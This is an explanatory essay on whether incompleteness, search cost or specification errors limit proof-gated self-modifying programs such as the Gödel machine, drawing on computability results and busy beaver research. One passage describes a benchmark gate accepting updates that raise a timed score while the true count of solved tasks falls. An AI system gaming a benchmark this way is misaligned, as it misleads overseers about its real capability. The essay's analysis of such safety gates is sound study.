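# Does incompleteness limit self-improvement in practice, compared with search cost and specification gaps?

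## What is an improvement that a fixed proof checker can never accept?

In recursive self-improvement, a program changes its own code, and the changed program then makes further changes. A change can make the program worse, so the designer needs a rule for deciding which changes to allow. The strictest rule is to require a mathematical proof. A proof-gated self-modifier is a program that rewrites itself only when its checker accepts a proof that the rewrite is an improvement. The checker is fixed, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs in one formal system, which the designer chose in advance.

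The rule is attractive for safety because a valid proof from true axioms cannot have a false conclusion, whereas test results can mislead. But some improvements have no proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and "this new code is better than the old code" can be such a statement. How much a self-improving program loses in this way is disputed. The loss also has to be compared with two more mundane problems: some proofs exist but take too much computation to find, and others are about a goal or a world that the designer described wrongly.

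### Formal systems and what they leave unproved

A formal system, here called T, consists of axioms and inference rules exact enough for a program to check. A proof in T is a finite sequence of statements, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements. The last statement is a theorem of T. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the natural numbers, has two axioms for addition: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 using these axioms takes a few lines, and a program can check each line by comparing symbols.

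This kind of checking doesn't require understanding the argument. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Alpöge does not yet understand all of it, but according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a group of independent mathematicians announced one day later that several checkers had verified every step.

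T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves the statement or its negation.

Whether T can prove a true statement depends partly on the statement's form. A Σ1 statement claims that some finite computation succeeds, for instance that a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1. If the claim is true, running the program and writing down its steps gives a proof in T. A Π1 statement claims that every one of infinitely many finite checks succeeds. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form because a finite search can check any given even number. A single failed check refutes a Π1 statement, but no finite number of successful checks proves it, so a proof needs a general argument, and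 T may not contain one.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system T with enough arithmetic is incomplete. He gave every formula and proof a code number, so that "x encodes a proof of y" becomes a relation between numbers that T can verify case by case. He then constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to the claim that no number encodes a T-proof of G. If T proved G, it could verify that proof and so prove that a proof of G exists. That would prove the negation of G and make T inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove G, and G is true because it amounts to the claim that no such proof exists. G is also a Π1 statement, a claim that every number passes a mechanical check. T can verify that any given number doesn't encode a proof of G, but it can't prove this for all numbers.

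The second incompleteness theorem concerns Con(T), the arithmetical statement that T proves no contradiction. Con(T) is also Π1, because it means that no number encodes a T-proof of 0 = 1. T can prove that Con(T) implies G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

Unprovability is always relative to one system, so neither theorem establishes that some truths are beyond proof altogether, a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* treats as a common misunderstanding. Anyone may add Con(T) to T as a new axiom, and the enlarged system then proves Con(T) in one line, but it cannot prove its own consistency statement. Some weaker theories are complete, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of natural numbers but no multiplication. Presburger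 arithmetic is of little use to a self-modifier, however, because a system that can describe the running of arbitrary programs has enough arithmetic for Gödel's argument to apply.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no single procedure can take an arbitrary program, always halt, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property. "Sorts every list correctly" is such a property. For any program A, we can write a new program that first runs A and then sorts its input by a standard method. The new program sorts correctly exactly when A halts, so a perfect detector of sorting programs would also detect which programs halt. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a single verifier that succeeds on all programs. It does not make any particular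 sorting program hard to verify, and textbooks contain many correctness proofs for sorting methods.

A gate, meaning a mechanism that accepts or rejects changes to a program, meets the same obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines this obstacle precisely. Let J(p) be the true quality of a program p, whether or not anyone can compute it, and call q an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For programs without a limit on running time, no gate that always halts is both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues concede that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. A proof gate, which accepts a change only if it is proved to be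 an improvement, is sound if its axioms are true, but it is not complete.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is the standard design for a system that modifies itself only after a proof justifies the change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) introduced it, and a fifth version of the description followed in December 2006. Nobody has built a full implementation.

The machine runs for one lifetime, divided into discrete time steps. Its memory s holds a clock, the latest input from the environment, the latest output, and the software p. At the start p has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher. The goal is to maximise a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards r from the present to the end of the machine's life, given the state of the memory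 and of the environment Env:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(end) | s, Env ]

The calculation includes computing time, because time the machine spends looking for proofs can't be spent earning reward in some other way.

The designer has to write all this down as axioms so that the proof searcher can reason about it. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. In Schmidhuber's sample axiom, a 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one at each step unless a jump is due. Reward axioms assign a cost to every instruction and a value to certain inputs, for example three units of reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Environment axioms restrict how inputs may depend on earlier outputs. They need not specify the environment fully, and may only name a set of probability distributions that includes the true one. A utility axiom defines u. The remaining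 axioms supply ordinary arithmetic and probability theory and the initial contents of the memory. Those contents include the text of p itself, which is possible because a program can contain what it needs to print its own text.

The proof searcher works through "proof techniques", which are small programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the running time. A technique can lengthen a proof only by appending an axiom, by applying an inference rule to earlier theorems, or by recording the observed contents of some part of the memory as a theorem. An invalid step cannot enter. The technique also writes a candidate piece of new code, the switchprog, into the memory. What it has to prove about this code is the target theorem, in which t₁ is a time step in the near future and the switchbit is a single bit that triggers the change:

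u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

This means that running the switchprog at t₁ yields more utility than not running it. When a proof ends in a statement of this form, the instruction check() tests whether t₁ is still in the future. If it is, check() sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the switchprog. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the protocol, the new code may then rewrite the whole memory except the clock and the input channel, which belong to the hardware. Even the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function can be replaced, but only if a proof from the old axioms shows that the replacement is better by the old utility function.

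The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of continuing to search, since a machine that leaves the bit at 0 may find a better rewrite later. Proving the target theorem therefore means proving that switching now beats waiting for whatever the search would produce. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted change is globally optimal relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be sound for the change to be an actual improvement. For example, T with the negation of Con(T) added is consistent if T is, but it proves a false statement.

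### Three ways to lose a better sorting routine

Suppose the proof searcher keeps its proof techniques in a list ordered by priority and re-sorts the list from time to time. The original code uses insertion sort, which places the entries one by one and needs about 250,000 comparisons for a shuffled list of 1,000 entries. A candidate rewrite uses merge sort instead, which sorts halves separately and then combines them, and needs about 10,000. A proof of the target theorem would show that both routines return the same list, that merge sort takes fewer steps at the lengths that occur, and that the time saved over the rest of the machine's life outweighs the time the rewrite takes. The proof need not include the exact utilities. Schmidhuber gives a nearly identical example, in which a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, and says it may be simple to prove the switch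 worthwhile without calculating its exact utility.

The machine can still fail to adopt a better routine, most radically when T contains no proof, of any length, that the routine is better. For example, the candidate can be changed so that, before sorting a list of n entries, it tests whether n is the code number of a T-proof of 0 = 1. If so, it returns the list unsorted, and otherwise it runs merge sort. The test is fast because a program can check a given proof mechanically. If T is consistent, the test never comes out positive, and the routine sorts every list correctly and quickly. Suppose that the machine will run forever, that it will sort lists of every length with whichever routine it installs today, and that the harm from one unsorted list would outweigh all the benefit of the added speed. Under axioms that describe this situation, the target theorem implies that no number encodes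 a T-proof of 0 = 1. This is Con(T), which T cannot prove. The rewrite is therefore an incompleteness-excluded improvement, meaning that it is better by the stated measure but T contains no proof that it is.

Nobody would write such a routine, and deleting the strange test would leave plain merge sort, which T can prove correct. A less artificial variant might divide an even-sized table into two blocks of prime size and crash if no such division exists. It never crashes if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture were true but unprovable in T, then T could not prove that the routine never crashes, even though every run would succeed.

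The machine can also miss out on plain merge sort, even though a proof exists, because of search cost, the time and memory needed to find that proof. The proof has to account for each machine instruction from the hardware axioms, which makes it far longer than the textbook version, and a search that tries all proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the length of the proof. A target theorem also names a time t₁, and check() discards a proof that arrives too late for it. The searcher can try again with a later t₁, but the benefit shrinks as the machine's remaining life does. After a long enough delay, the rewrite no longer has a net benefit and the target theorem is false. Proofs are even harder to find in learning systems, because the evidence about performance is noisy. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for replacing proofs with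 statistical certificates.

From the outside, an improvement with no proof in T looks the same as one whose proof takes too much computation to find, because in both cases the search continues without finding a proof. No general test can separate the two cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a program can list the theorems of such a system one after another, but no program can decide for every statement whether it will ever appear on the list. A faster computer or a better search method can bring more of the existing proofs within reach, but proving a statement that T does not prove requires a new axiom.

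A specification gap exists when the formal goal differs from what the designer wanted, or when the formal description of the world is wrong. Such a gap can block good changes and also let bad ones through, whereas unprovability and search cost can only block changes. Merge sort, for example, needs extra working memory. If the hardware axioms overstate the time needed to access this memory, T may prove that merge sort is slower, and the machine keeps insertion sort although every proof is valid and the search was quick. If the axioms instead assign the same time to every memory access, but a long list on the real machine spills over from fast memory into slow memory, T may prove an advantage that does not exist, and the machine installs a routine that slows it down.

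The goal can be wrong in the same way as the hardware description. Moser and colleagues construct an example from 2k tasks and a benchmark with a time limit. The first program solves all the tasks, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve one of the slow ones. After k updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to k, while the true number of solved tasks has fallen from 2k to k. A gate that measures the benchmark score without error accepts every update.

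Lean users face a small version of this problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people must confirm that the statement is the intended one. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers did this for the Riemann hypothesis and also confirmed that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. They could compare the statement with a precise original, whereas axioms about a computer and its surroundings can only be compared with the physical things they describe.

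### A negligible loss or a ceiling

The dispute is over improvements that have no proof at all. Schmidhuber writes that the limits of provability "should not worry us", since humans cannot do much either when a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness. He calls the environments and utility functions that block every target theorem pathological, and he considers the infinite domains of Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its life. Moser and colleagues report that every gate with a fixed proof system misses infinitely many true improvements, however much computing time it has. They present this as a worst case and do not infer that self-improvement must stall. Others argue that recursive self-improvement has a ceiling, because a system confined to T will eventually exhaust the improvements that T can certify while better programs remain out of its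 reach. The importance of this limit depends largely on whether the missed programs are mostly oddities like the sorting routine with the consistency test, which have a provable counterpart of equal value, or include some that have none. Schmidhuber's comparison with humans is also open to challenge, because a designer who trusts T can adopt Con(T) as an axiom, a step that T itself does not justify.

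## Why must a fixed checker miss some true improvements, and what do they look like?

Moser and colleagues show that no gate that always halts is both sound and complete by constructing, for each such gate, a program that it gets wrong. They measure a program p's quality as J(p), which is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, including when p runs forever. The only possible improvement is from 0 to 1.

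### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Let V be a gate that always halts, with V(p, q) = 1 if it accepts replacing p with q and 0 if it rejects the change. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that computes V(p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement. If it rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and the gate has blocked a real improvement. Such a q exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result showing that a program can obtain and use its own text.

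The construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Randomness doesn't help. If a gate that flips coins gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, someone could simulate every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. That would yield a gate that never errs, and no such gate exists. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an attacker from writing q, but the gate would still be wrong about q.

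Moser and colleagues' second theorem is that no search procedure can return an improvement from every list of proposals that contains one, even when it is also given the code that generates the list. This task requires less than a verdict on every candidate. In the list that defeats a given procedure, the first entry is a program q and every other entry is a copy of p. When q runs, it applies the procedure to this same list and outputs 0 if the procedure returns q and 1 otherwise. If the procedure returns q, then q is worthless. If it doesn't, then q was the only improvement on the list, and the procedure failed to return it.

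However, incompleteness does not exclude these candidates. When the gate rejects q, q halts and outputs 1, and the record of that run proves it. T can also prove that p outputs 0, so T proves that q is better than p, and a checker that received this proof would accept q. The gate fails because it has to decide before q has finished running. If V searches for a proof for a million steps, then proving that q is better takes more than a million steps. Without the limit, V would search forever and q, which needs V's verdict, would never halt, so q would not be an improvement.

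### Improvements without a proof of any length

To show that some improvements have no proof, Moser and colleagues compare two sets of pairs (p, q). The first contains every pair in which q truly improves on p. The second contains every pair that a fixed proof checker would accept given the right proof. A program can list the second set by generating and checking every possible proof in turn.

No program can list all the true improvements. Let q be a program that outputs 1. Then (p, q) is a true improvement exactly when p never outputs 1 on input 0. If a program could list all such p, we could find out whether any given program ever outputs 1 on input 0 by running it and watching the list until it either outputs 1 or appears on the list. This would solve a version of the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. A program can list the pairs that the checker accepts, and since the checker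 is sound, all of them are true improvements. The checker must therefore miss some true improvements. It misses infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, a program could add them to the list of accepted pairs and so list every true improvement.

Program q improves on program p if q outputs 1 and p does not. The statement that q outputs 1 is Σ1, so T proves it whenever it is true. If p halts with some other output, T can also prove that p does not output 1. If p runs forever, T may be unable to prove that p does not output 1, because this is a Π1 statement. Under this score, the checker therefore misses an improvement only when p runs forever and T cannot prove that it does. *Why the Concept of Computational Complexity is Hard for Verifiable Mathematics* (Hromkovič, 2015) shows that there are infinitely many programs like this p.

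So the obstacle is proving that the old program is bad. Someone who has waited a year for a program's output has no proof that it won't arrive tomorrow. The same problem arises with finer scores. Suppose J counts how many of 100 tasks a program solves, with no time limit. "The new program solves at least 60" is Σ1, so if it is true, a finite run can confirm it. "The old program solves at most 50" may require a proof that the program never finishes the other 50. With a time limit, both claims would be finite checks. Proving the Gödel machine's target theorem likewise requires an upper bound on the utility of leaving the old code in place.

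### Which claims of improvement are at risk

When people call a program better, they usually mean something more ordinary than J. The table sorts some common claims by logical form, assuming that a program can check whether an answer is right.

| Claim | What has to hold | If true, does T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new program solves these 500 test problems | 500 finite runs succeed (Σ1) | Always |
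| It solves each of them within a million steps | 500 runs of limited length succeed | Always, and T refutes the claim if it is false |
| It solves a problem on which the old program runs forever | One run succeeds (Σ1) and another never ends (Π1) | Not always |
| It never needs more than 20n² steps on an input of length n | Every run stays within a stated limit (Π1) | Not always |
| It always gives the same output as the old program, and both keep to stated time limits | Every pair of finite runs agrees (Π1) | Not always |
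| It halts on every input, with no limit stated | Every input has some finite run (more complex than Π1) | Not always |

Incompleteness does not affect a system that judges its changes by a fixed set of tests, because claims about those tests are in the first two rows. It matters for claims about all inputs, where a proof is also most valuable.

### A guard that fits any program

Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, show that a program whose correctness T cannot prove can still be short, fast and easy to understand. Their T can be any system that includes Peano arithmetic, has axioms that a program can list, and proves no false statement of arithmetic. For every program p, there is a program q that computes the same function, although T does not prove that it does. The length of q is at most a small constant times that of p, and its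 running time is at most a small constant times the sum of p's running time, p's length and the length of the input.

In outline, q is p with a guard in front:

1. On input x, spend a short time, proportional to the length of x, looking for a T-proof that q and p compute the same function. The search covers more proofs as x grows.
2. If the search finds one, output p(x) + 1.
3. Otherwise, output p(x).

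Suppose T proved the two programs equivalent. Then for every large enough x, the search would find the proof and q would output p(x) + 1. The programs would then differ, so T would have proved a falsehood, contrary to the assumption about T. So no such proof exists, the guard never triggers, and q always gives the same output as p.

This argument requires p to halt on infinitely many inputs, since otherwise there may be no large x on which the outputs differ. For the remaining programs, Case and Ralston use a guard that outputs 0 when it finds a proof. No program can produce a single suitable q for every p, but the version above works for any p that always halts. One of their examples is a fast procedure that checks whether a string is a well-formed formula of propositional logic. With the guard added, it still accepts the same strings, but T cannot prove this.

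Case and Ralston's q is slightly slower than p, but a small change makes it much faster. Let p be insertion sort. Given a list of n entries, the new q spends n steps looking for a T-proof that q and p compute the same function. If it finds one, it returns the sorted list with the last entry missing. Otherwise it runs merge sort. By the same reasoning, the search never finds a proof, so q sorts every list correctly. On 1,000 entries, the search adds only 1,000 steps to merge sort's roughly 10,000 comparisons. If a search step takes about as long as a comparison, q is still more than 20 times as fast as p. Under any measure that requires correct results on all lists, q is an incompleteness-excluded improvement.

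Someone who trusts T can see that q is correct. If T proved that q and p were equivalent, it would also prove that the guard finds this proof at some length n and that the two programs then return different lists, so T would be inconsistent. This whole argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that q sorts correctly if T is consistent. To prove outright that q sorts correctly, T lacks only Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, as with the routine that tests whether the length of a list encodes a T-proof of 0 = 1. A checker with Con(T) as an extra axiom would accept q, but one could then write a new guarded program for that checker.

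### Whether a provable substitute always exists

Nobody needs q, since removing its guard leaves plain merge sort. A proof-gated self-modifier loses nothing by rejecting q and installing merge sort instead.

This reply works whenever someone has made an unprovable program by adding a guard to a provable one. Hromkovič's examples of unprovable running times are also built this way. He takes a program M that never halts, although T cannot prove this, and two algorithms for the same problem: A, which takes exponential time, and B, which takes polynomial time. The combined algorithm simulates M for as many steps as the input is long. If M halts within those steps, it runs A, and otherwise it runs B. T can prove that the combined algorithm is correct, since A and B both give correct answers. The combined algorithm also runs in polynomial time, but T cannot prove this, because doing so would amount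 to proving that M never halts. The provable substitute is B without the guard.

The reply is weaker if the odd program is the one already installed. Suppose the self-modifier's only description of its task is its current code, so T must prove every replacement equivalent to that code. Sachse-Åkerlind (1983) shows in *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory* that this requirement can exclude every fast program. Take an easily computed function f and a time limit r(x), which may grow as quickly as we like. Sachse-Åkerlind constructs a program p′ that, on input x, lists the first x + 1 programs that T proves equivalent to p′ and checks whether any of them finishes on x in fewer than r(x) steps. If some do, p′ outputs a number larger than all their outputs. If none do, it outputs f(x).

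If a program on the list finished in time, its output would differ from that of p′, even though T had proved them equivalent. This cannot happen if T is sound, so p′ always outputs f(x), and every program that T proves equivalent to p′ takes at least r(x) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The function f may take only linear time to compute, while r may grow faster than any exponential. Replacing p′ with an ordinary program for f would then reduce the running time from more than exponential to linear, but T cannot prove that the two programs compute the same function.

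*Optimization among provably equivalent programs* (Young, 1977), whose results Sachse-Åkerlind surveys, gives a still stranger case. For any program that T proves halts on every input, and any fixed amount of speed-up, such as from 2ᵗ steps to t, there is a second program (its twin) that computes the same function and has the following property. For every program that T proves equivalent to the twin, there is another program that T proves is equivalent to it and faster by this amount on all but finitely many inputs.

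If the function is sorting, a self-modifier that starts from the twin can keep making provable, exponential speedups forever without ever reaching merge sort. If T could prove merge sort equivalent to the twin, merge sort would also have an exponentially faster equivalent. That is impossible, because any sorting program needs at least n steps to write down n entries. So a system's performance can stay below a fixed limit even though the system never runs out of improvements that T can certify.

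The designer can avoid both traps by specifying the task independently of the old code, for example as "return the same entries in ascending order". T can prove that merge sort does this. T then doesn't need to prove that the old program sorts correctly, provided that a correct answer is worth at least as much as any other and that early answers are worth more than late ones. It only has to show that the old program is slower, which it can do for any particular list by running the old program for longer than merge sort takes. Much old software has no specification except its code, but that code doesn't normally search for proofs about itself.

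Some problems have no fastest program, even approximately, and an independent specification does not help with them. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, published in 1967, shows that for any computable amount of speed-up, there is a problem with this property: given any program that solves it, another program solves it faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs.

Proofs cannot keep up with this sequence of ever-faster programs. An algorithm M from Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, makes this clear. M starts from a specification of the problem, which may be a slow program p\*. It goes through all proofs in T, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time bound. Meanwhile it runs the program with the best bound found so far. If p is such a program and t_p(x) is its time bound, then

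time_M(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_{t_p}(x) + c_p

where time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to compute the bound, and d_p and c_p are constants that may be enormous but do not depend on x. If we use p's actual running time as the bound, M is at most a constant factor slower than p, apart from the added constant.

If M is run on one of Blum's problems with exponential speed-up, it solves the problem, so by Blum's theorem some program q solves it exponentially faster. If T could prove that q solves the problem, M would be at most a constant factor slower than q, which contradicts the exponential gap, so T cannot prove that q is correct. The same holds for every program as fast as q. Hutter writes that M avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without a correctness proof, but on these problems that includes every program exponentially faster than M.

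M, a sensible algorithm rather than a trick, can also be an excluded improvement. It runs whatever T proves correct, so its correctness depends on T proving only true statements about programs. In general, T cannot prove this about itself.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes the problems as artificially constructed to prove the theorem, and contrasts them with the wide class of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Factoring a large number is an example, since multiplying the factors confirms the answer. For this class, Levin search runs all programs in parallel, giving each l-bit program a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, and checks their outputs until one is correct. It therefore takes at most 2ˡ times as long as any l-bit program that finds the answer, including the time to check it.

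This guarantee covers all programs, including those about which T proves nothing. T can also prove that Levin search never returns a wrong answer, because the search checks every answer first. So for these problems there is always a provably correct substitute that is slower by at most a constant factor. That factor is too large to be practical, since it is about 10³⁰¹ for a program of only 1,000 bits.

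A method that uses less computation is to run a single untrusted candidate, check its answer, and fall back on the old program if the answer is wrong or late. T can prove that this combination is correct whatever the candidate does. But T may be unable to prove that the combination is faster on all inputs, in which case a gate that requires a proof of improvement would still reject it.

**When the running time is unprovable.** Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft constructed a machine that takes n² steps on inputs of length n, although T cannot prove that it takes fewer than 2ⁿ. As Sachse-Åkerlind reports, Hartmanis later asked whether some other program for the same problem always has a provable running time. He found that for certain time limits, some problem has a program that stays within the limit, but no program that provably does. He found no such gap for memory limits that equal the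 memory use of some program that always halts and uses more memory than the length of its input. These include the usual limits, such as n² or 2ⁿ.

Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani (2020), in *On the Existence of Hidden Machines in Computational Time Hierarchies*, describe a function F that always halts but that T cannot place in any class of running times. On input n, the program for F lists the programs that T proves to halt on every input, using only proofs with code numbers up to n. It runs them on all inputs up to n and returns a number larger than any of their outputs. If T is sound, all these programs halt, and so does F. (Abrahão and colleagues assume only that T is consistent, but a consistent system can wrongly prove that a program halts, and F would then get stuck.)

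T cannot prove that any program for F always halts, so there is no provable substitute. If T could prove this, that program would appear on the list and F would have to exceed its own value. Little is lost in practice, because F eventually grows faster than every function computed by a program that T proves always halts. Those functions include 2ⁿ and towers of exponentials of any fixed height, so a computer would soon be unable to write down F's values.

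### Judging all programs or choosing some of them

In his FAQ, Schmidhuber asks whether Rice's theorem or Blum's theorem is a problem for the Gödel machine, and answers, "Not at all." The machine can still use provable improvements in any part of its software. He cites Blum's theorem next to the cases he calls pathological. The examples above mostly fit that description, since almost all involve either a program that refers to T's own proofs or a problem designed to defeat every program on some list. But if "pathological" means that an equally good provable program is always available, Blum's theorem shows that this is wrong.

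Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give undecidability a larger role, including the undecidability of improvement among the key properties of self-improving programs. Undecidability alone doesn't force recursive self-improvement to stop, because, like Rice's theorem, it is about judging all programs. Self-improvement needs only a supply of good candidates that the checker can accept, and the designer can influence where these candidates come from. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateaus of existing language-model systems to unreliable self-evaluation and to training on the models' own outputs, rather than to missing proofs.

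A programmer who derives a program from its specification, justifying each step, ends up with both a program and a proof. A proposer that works this way never sends the checker an arbitrary program. Moser and colleagues' theorem about search doesn't rule this out, because it concerns procedures that must work for every possible list of proposals, including lists designed to defeat them. Moser and colleagues suggest restrictions that might restore guarantees, such as using proposers that cannot react to the gate, or limiting the language for updates so that a program can always compute an update's effect on the score. It is still an open problem which restriction restores which guarantee.

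Hutter similarly observes that, in practice, people usually solve well-specified problems by inventing an algorithm and proving that it works, and that they can often prove a good time bound too. Requiring a proof therefore rules out few useful algorithms for such problems. He concedes that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

Whether T can verify a rewrite also depends on the programming language. Case and Ralston construct a language that can express every computable function, but in which T cannot prove any two different programs equivalent. A self-modifier using T could never prove that a rewrite in this language preserves what its code computes. The language is artificial, but it shows that provability depends on how a program is written as well as on what it computes. This gives the designer some control, because T may be able to verify one program for a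 function but not another.

Sachse-Åkerlind is less confident that natural programs are safe. Any program has an equivalent that needs only slightly more time and memory, but for which T cannot prove that any program computes the same function within a chosen time limit. Considering only fast programs, or only programs that provably halt, therefore doesn't avoid the problem. There is also no general way to tell whether the program used to define a task is one of these problematic equivalents. Sachse-Åkerlind writes that "it is only a hope" that natural definitions are free of the problem.

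## How soon does unprovability appear among small or natural programs?

Researchers can test part of Sachse-Åkerlind's hope. They can go through all programs in order of size and see up to what size every program's behaviour is provable. They can also work out which axioms the theorems of ordinary mathematics need.

### All programs with five states

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem in 1962. It concerns Turing machines, a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. The machine is always in one of n states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or tells the machine to halt. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of 0s.

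Proving the value of S(n) requires showing that every n-state machine either halts within S(n) steps or never halts. "This machine never halts" is a Π1 statement, so T can prove the value of S(n) only if it can prove every true statement of this kind about n-state machines. No sound T can do this for every n. If one could, a program could find S(n) by searching T's theorems, run any n-state machine for that many steps, and so solve the halting problem.

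Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) = 47,176,870. There are almost 17 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never reaches. Leaving out these duplicates reduced the list to 181,385,789 machines. The proof runs them through deciders, programs that try to determine whether a machine halts. For a machine that runs forever, most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one and no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave once inside. Such a set gives a finite proof that the machine never halts.

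All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq (now called Rocq), the proof checker that verified the whole result. By 25 July 2026, volunteers had also translated the proof into Lean, most of it with Claude's help, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026).

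The natural choice of T here is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). Adding the axiom of choice gives ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics, but doesn't change which machines T can prove non-halting. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that the S(5) proof uses nothing that ZF lacks, so ZF settles every five-state machine. People had expected much less. Radó wrote in 1963 that even four states seemed "entirely hopeless", and Allen Brady, who later settled that case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5).

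The result covers only runs that start on a blank tape. Proving a claim about all inputs can be much harder for the same machine. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether some five-state machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program written on its tape. If such a machine exists, there are inputs on which ZF cannot settle its behaviour.

### Six states

The list for six states has about 33 billion machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 of them were still open on 30 October 2026, counting machines as one when solving one also solves the other. Without this grouping, 1,303 were open, or about one in 25 million. The number is falling quickly. BusyBeaverWiki lists 1,618 open machines in October 2025 and 999 at the end of August 2026, and the newsletter credits AI solvers with much of the recent progress.

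The best-known open machine is Antihydra. Its table amounts to a rule that replaces a number x with 3x/2 if x is even and with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence starts 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. The machine halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. These first ten terms include three odd numbers and seven even ones.

Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. It halts only if a score that rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one drops below zero. If the numbers were even or odd at random, the chance p of the score ever falling by one point would satisfy p = 1/2 + p³/2, because an odd number lowers the score by one immediately, while an even number leaves three points to lose. The solution below 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In simulations the score has climbed above a billion, so under this assumption the chance of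 halting is less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million. This calculation is not a proof, because the numbers are not random.

If Antihydra runs forever only because its numbers behave as if random, a proof may have no structure to work with. That is a reason to suspect that it is unprovable that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody has shown this. The busy beaver community calls Antihydra a Cryptid, an open machine whose behaviour depends on a hard arithmetical question, and had recognised 18 Cryptids with six states by August 2026. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used an AI system at Google DeepMind to find and prove exact arithmetical rules for eleven more open machines, which they provisionally class as Cryptids.

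Many of these rules resemble the Collatz problem, which asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can answer every question of a generalised Collatz type. A Cryptid is independent of ZFC if ZFC proves neither that it halts nor that it doesn't. Dos Santos and colleagues point out that Conway's result does not make any particular Cryptid independent, and they call it speculative to suggest that six-state Cryptids are close to being independent.

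The Riemann hypothesis shows that an open question can turn out to be provable. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts exactly if the hypothesis is false, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). Nobody knew then whether it halts. Two months later, according to Understanding AI, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis and several checkers verified the proof, so the machine never halts.

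### The smallest machine known to escape ZF

People build a machine that ZF certainly cannot settle by having it list all proofs in ZF and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because that would prove Con(ZF). If the machine has n states, ZF also cannot prove the value of S(n). Given such a proof, simulating the machine for S(n) + 1 steps would be enough to prove in ZF that it never halts.

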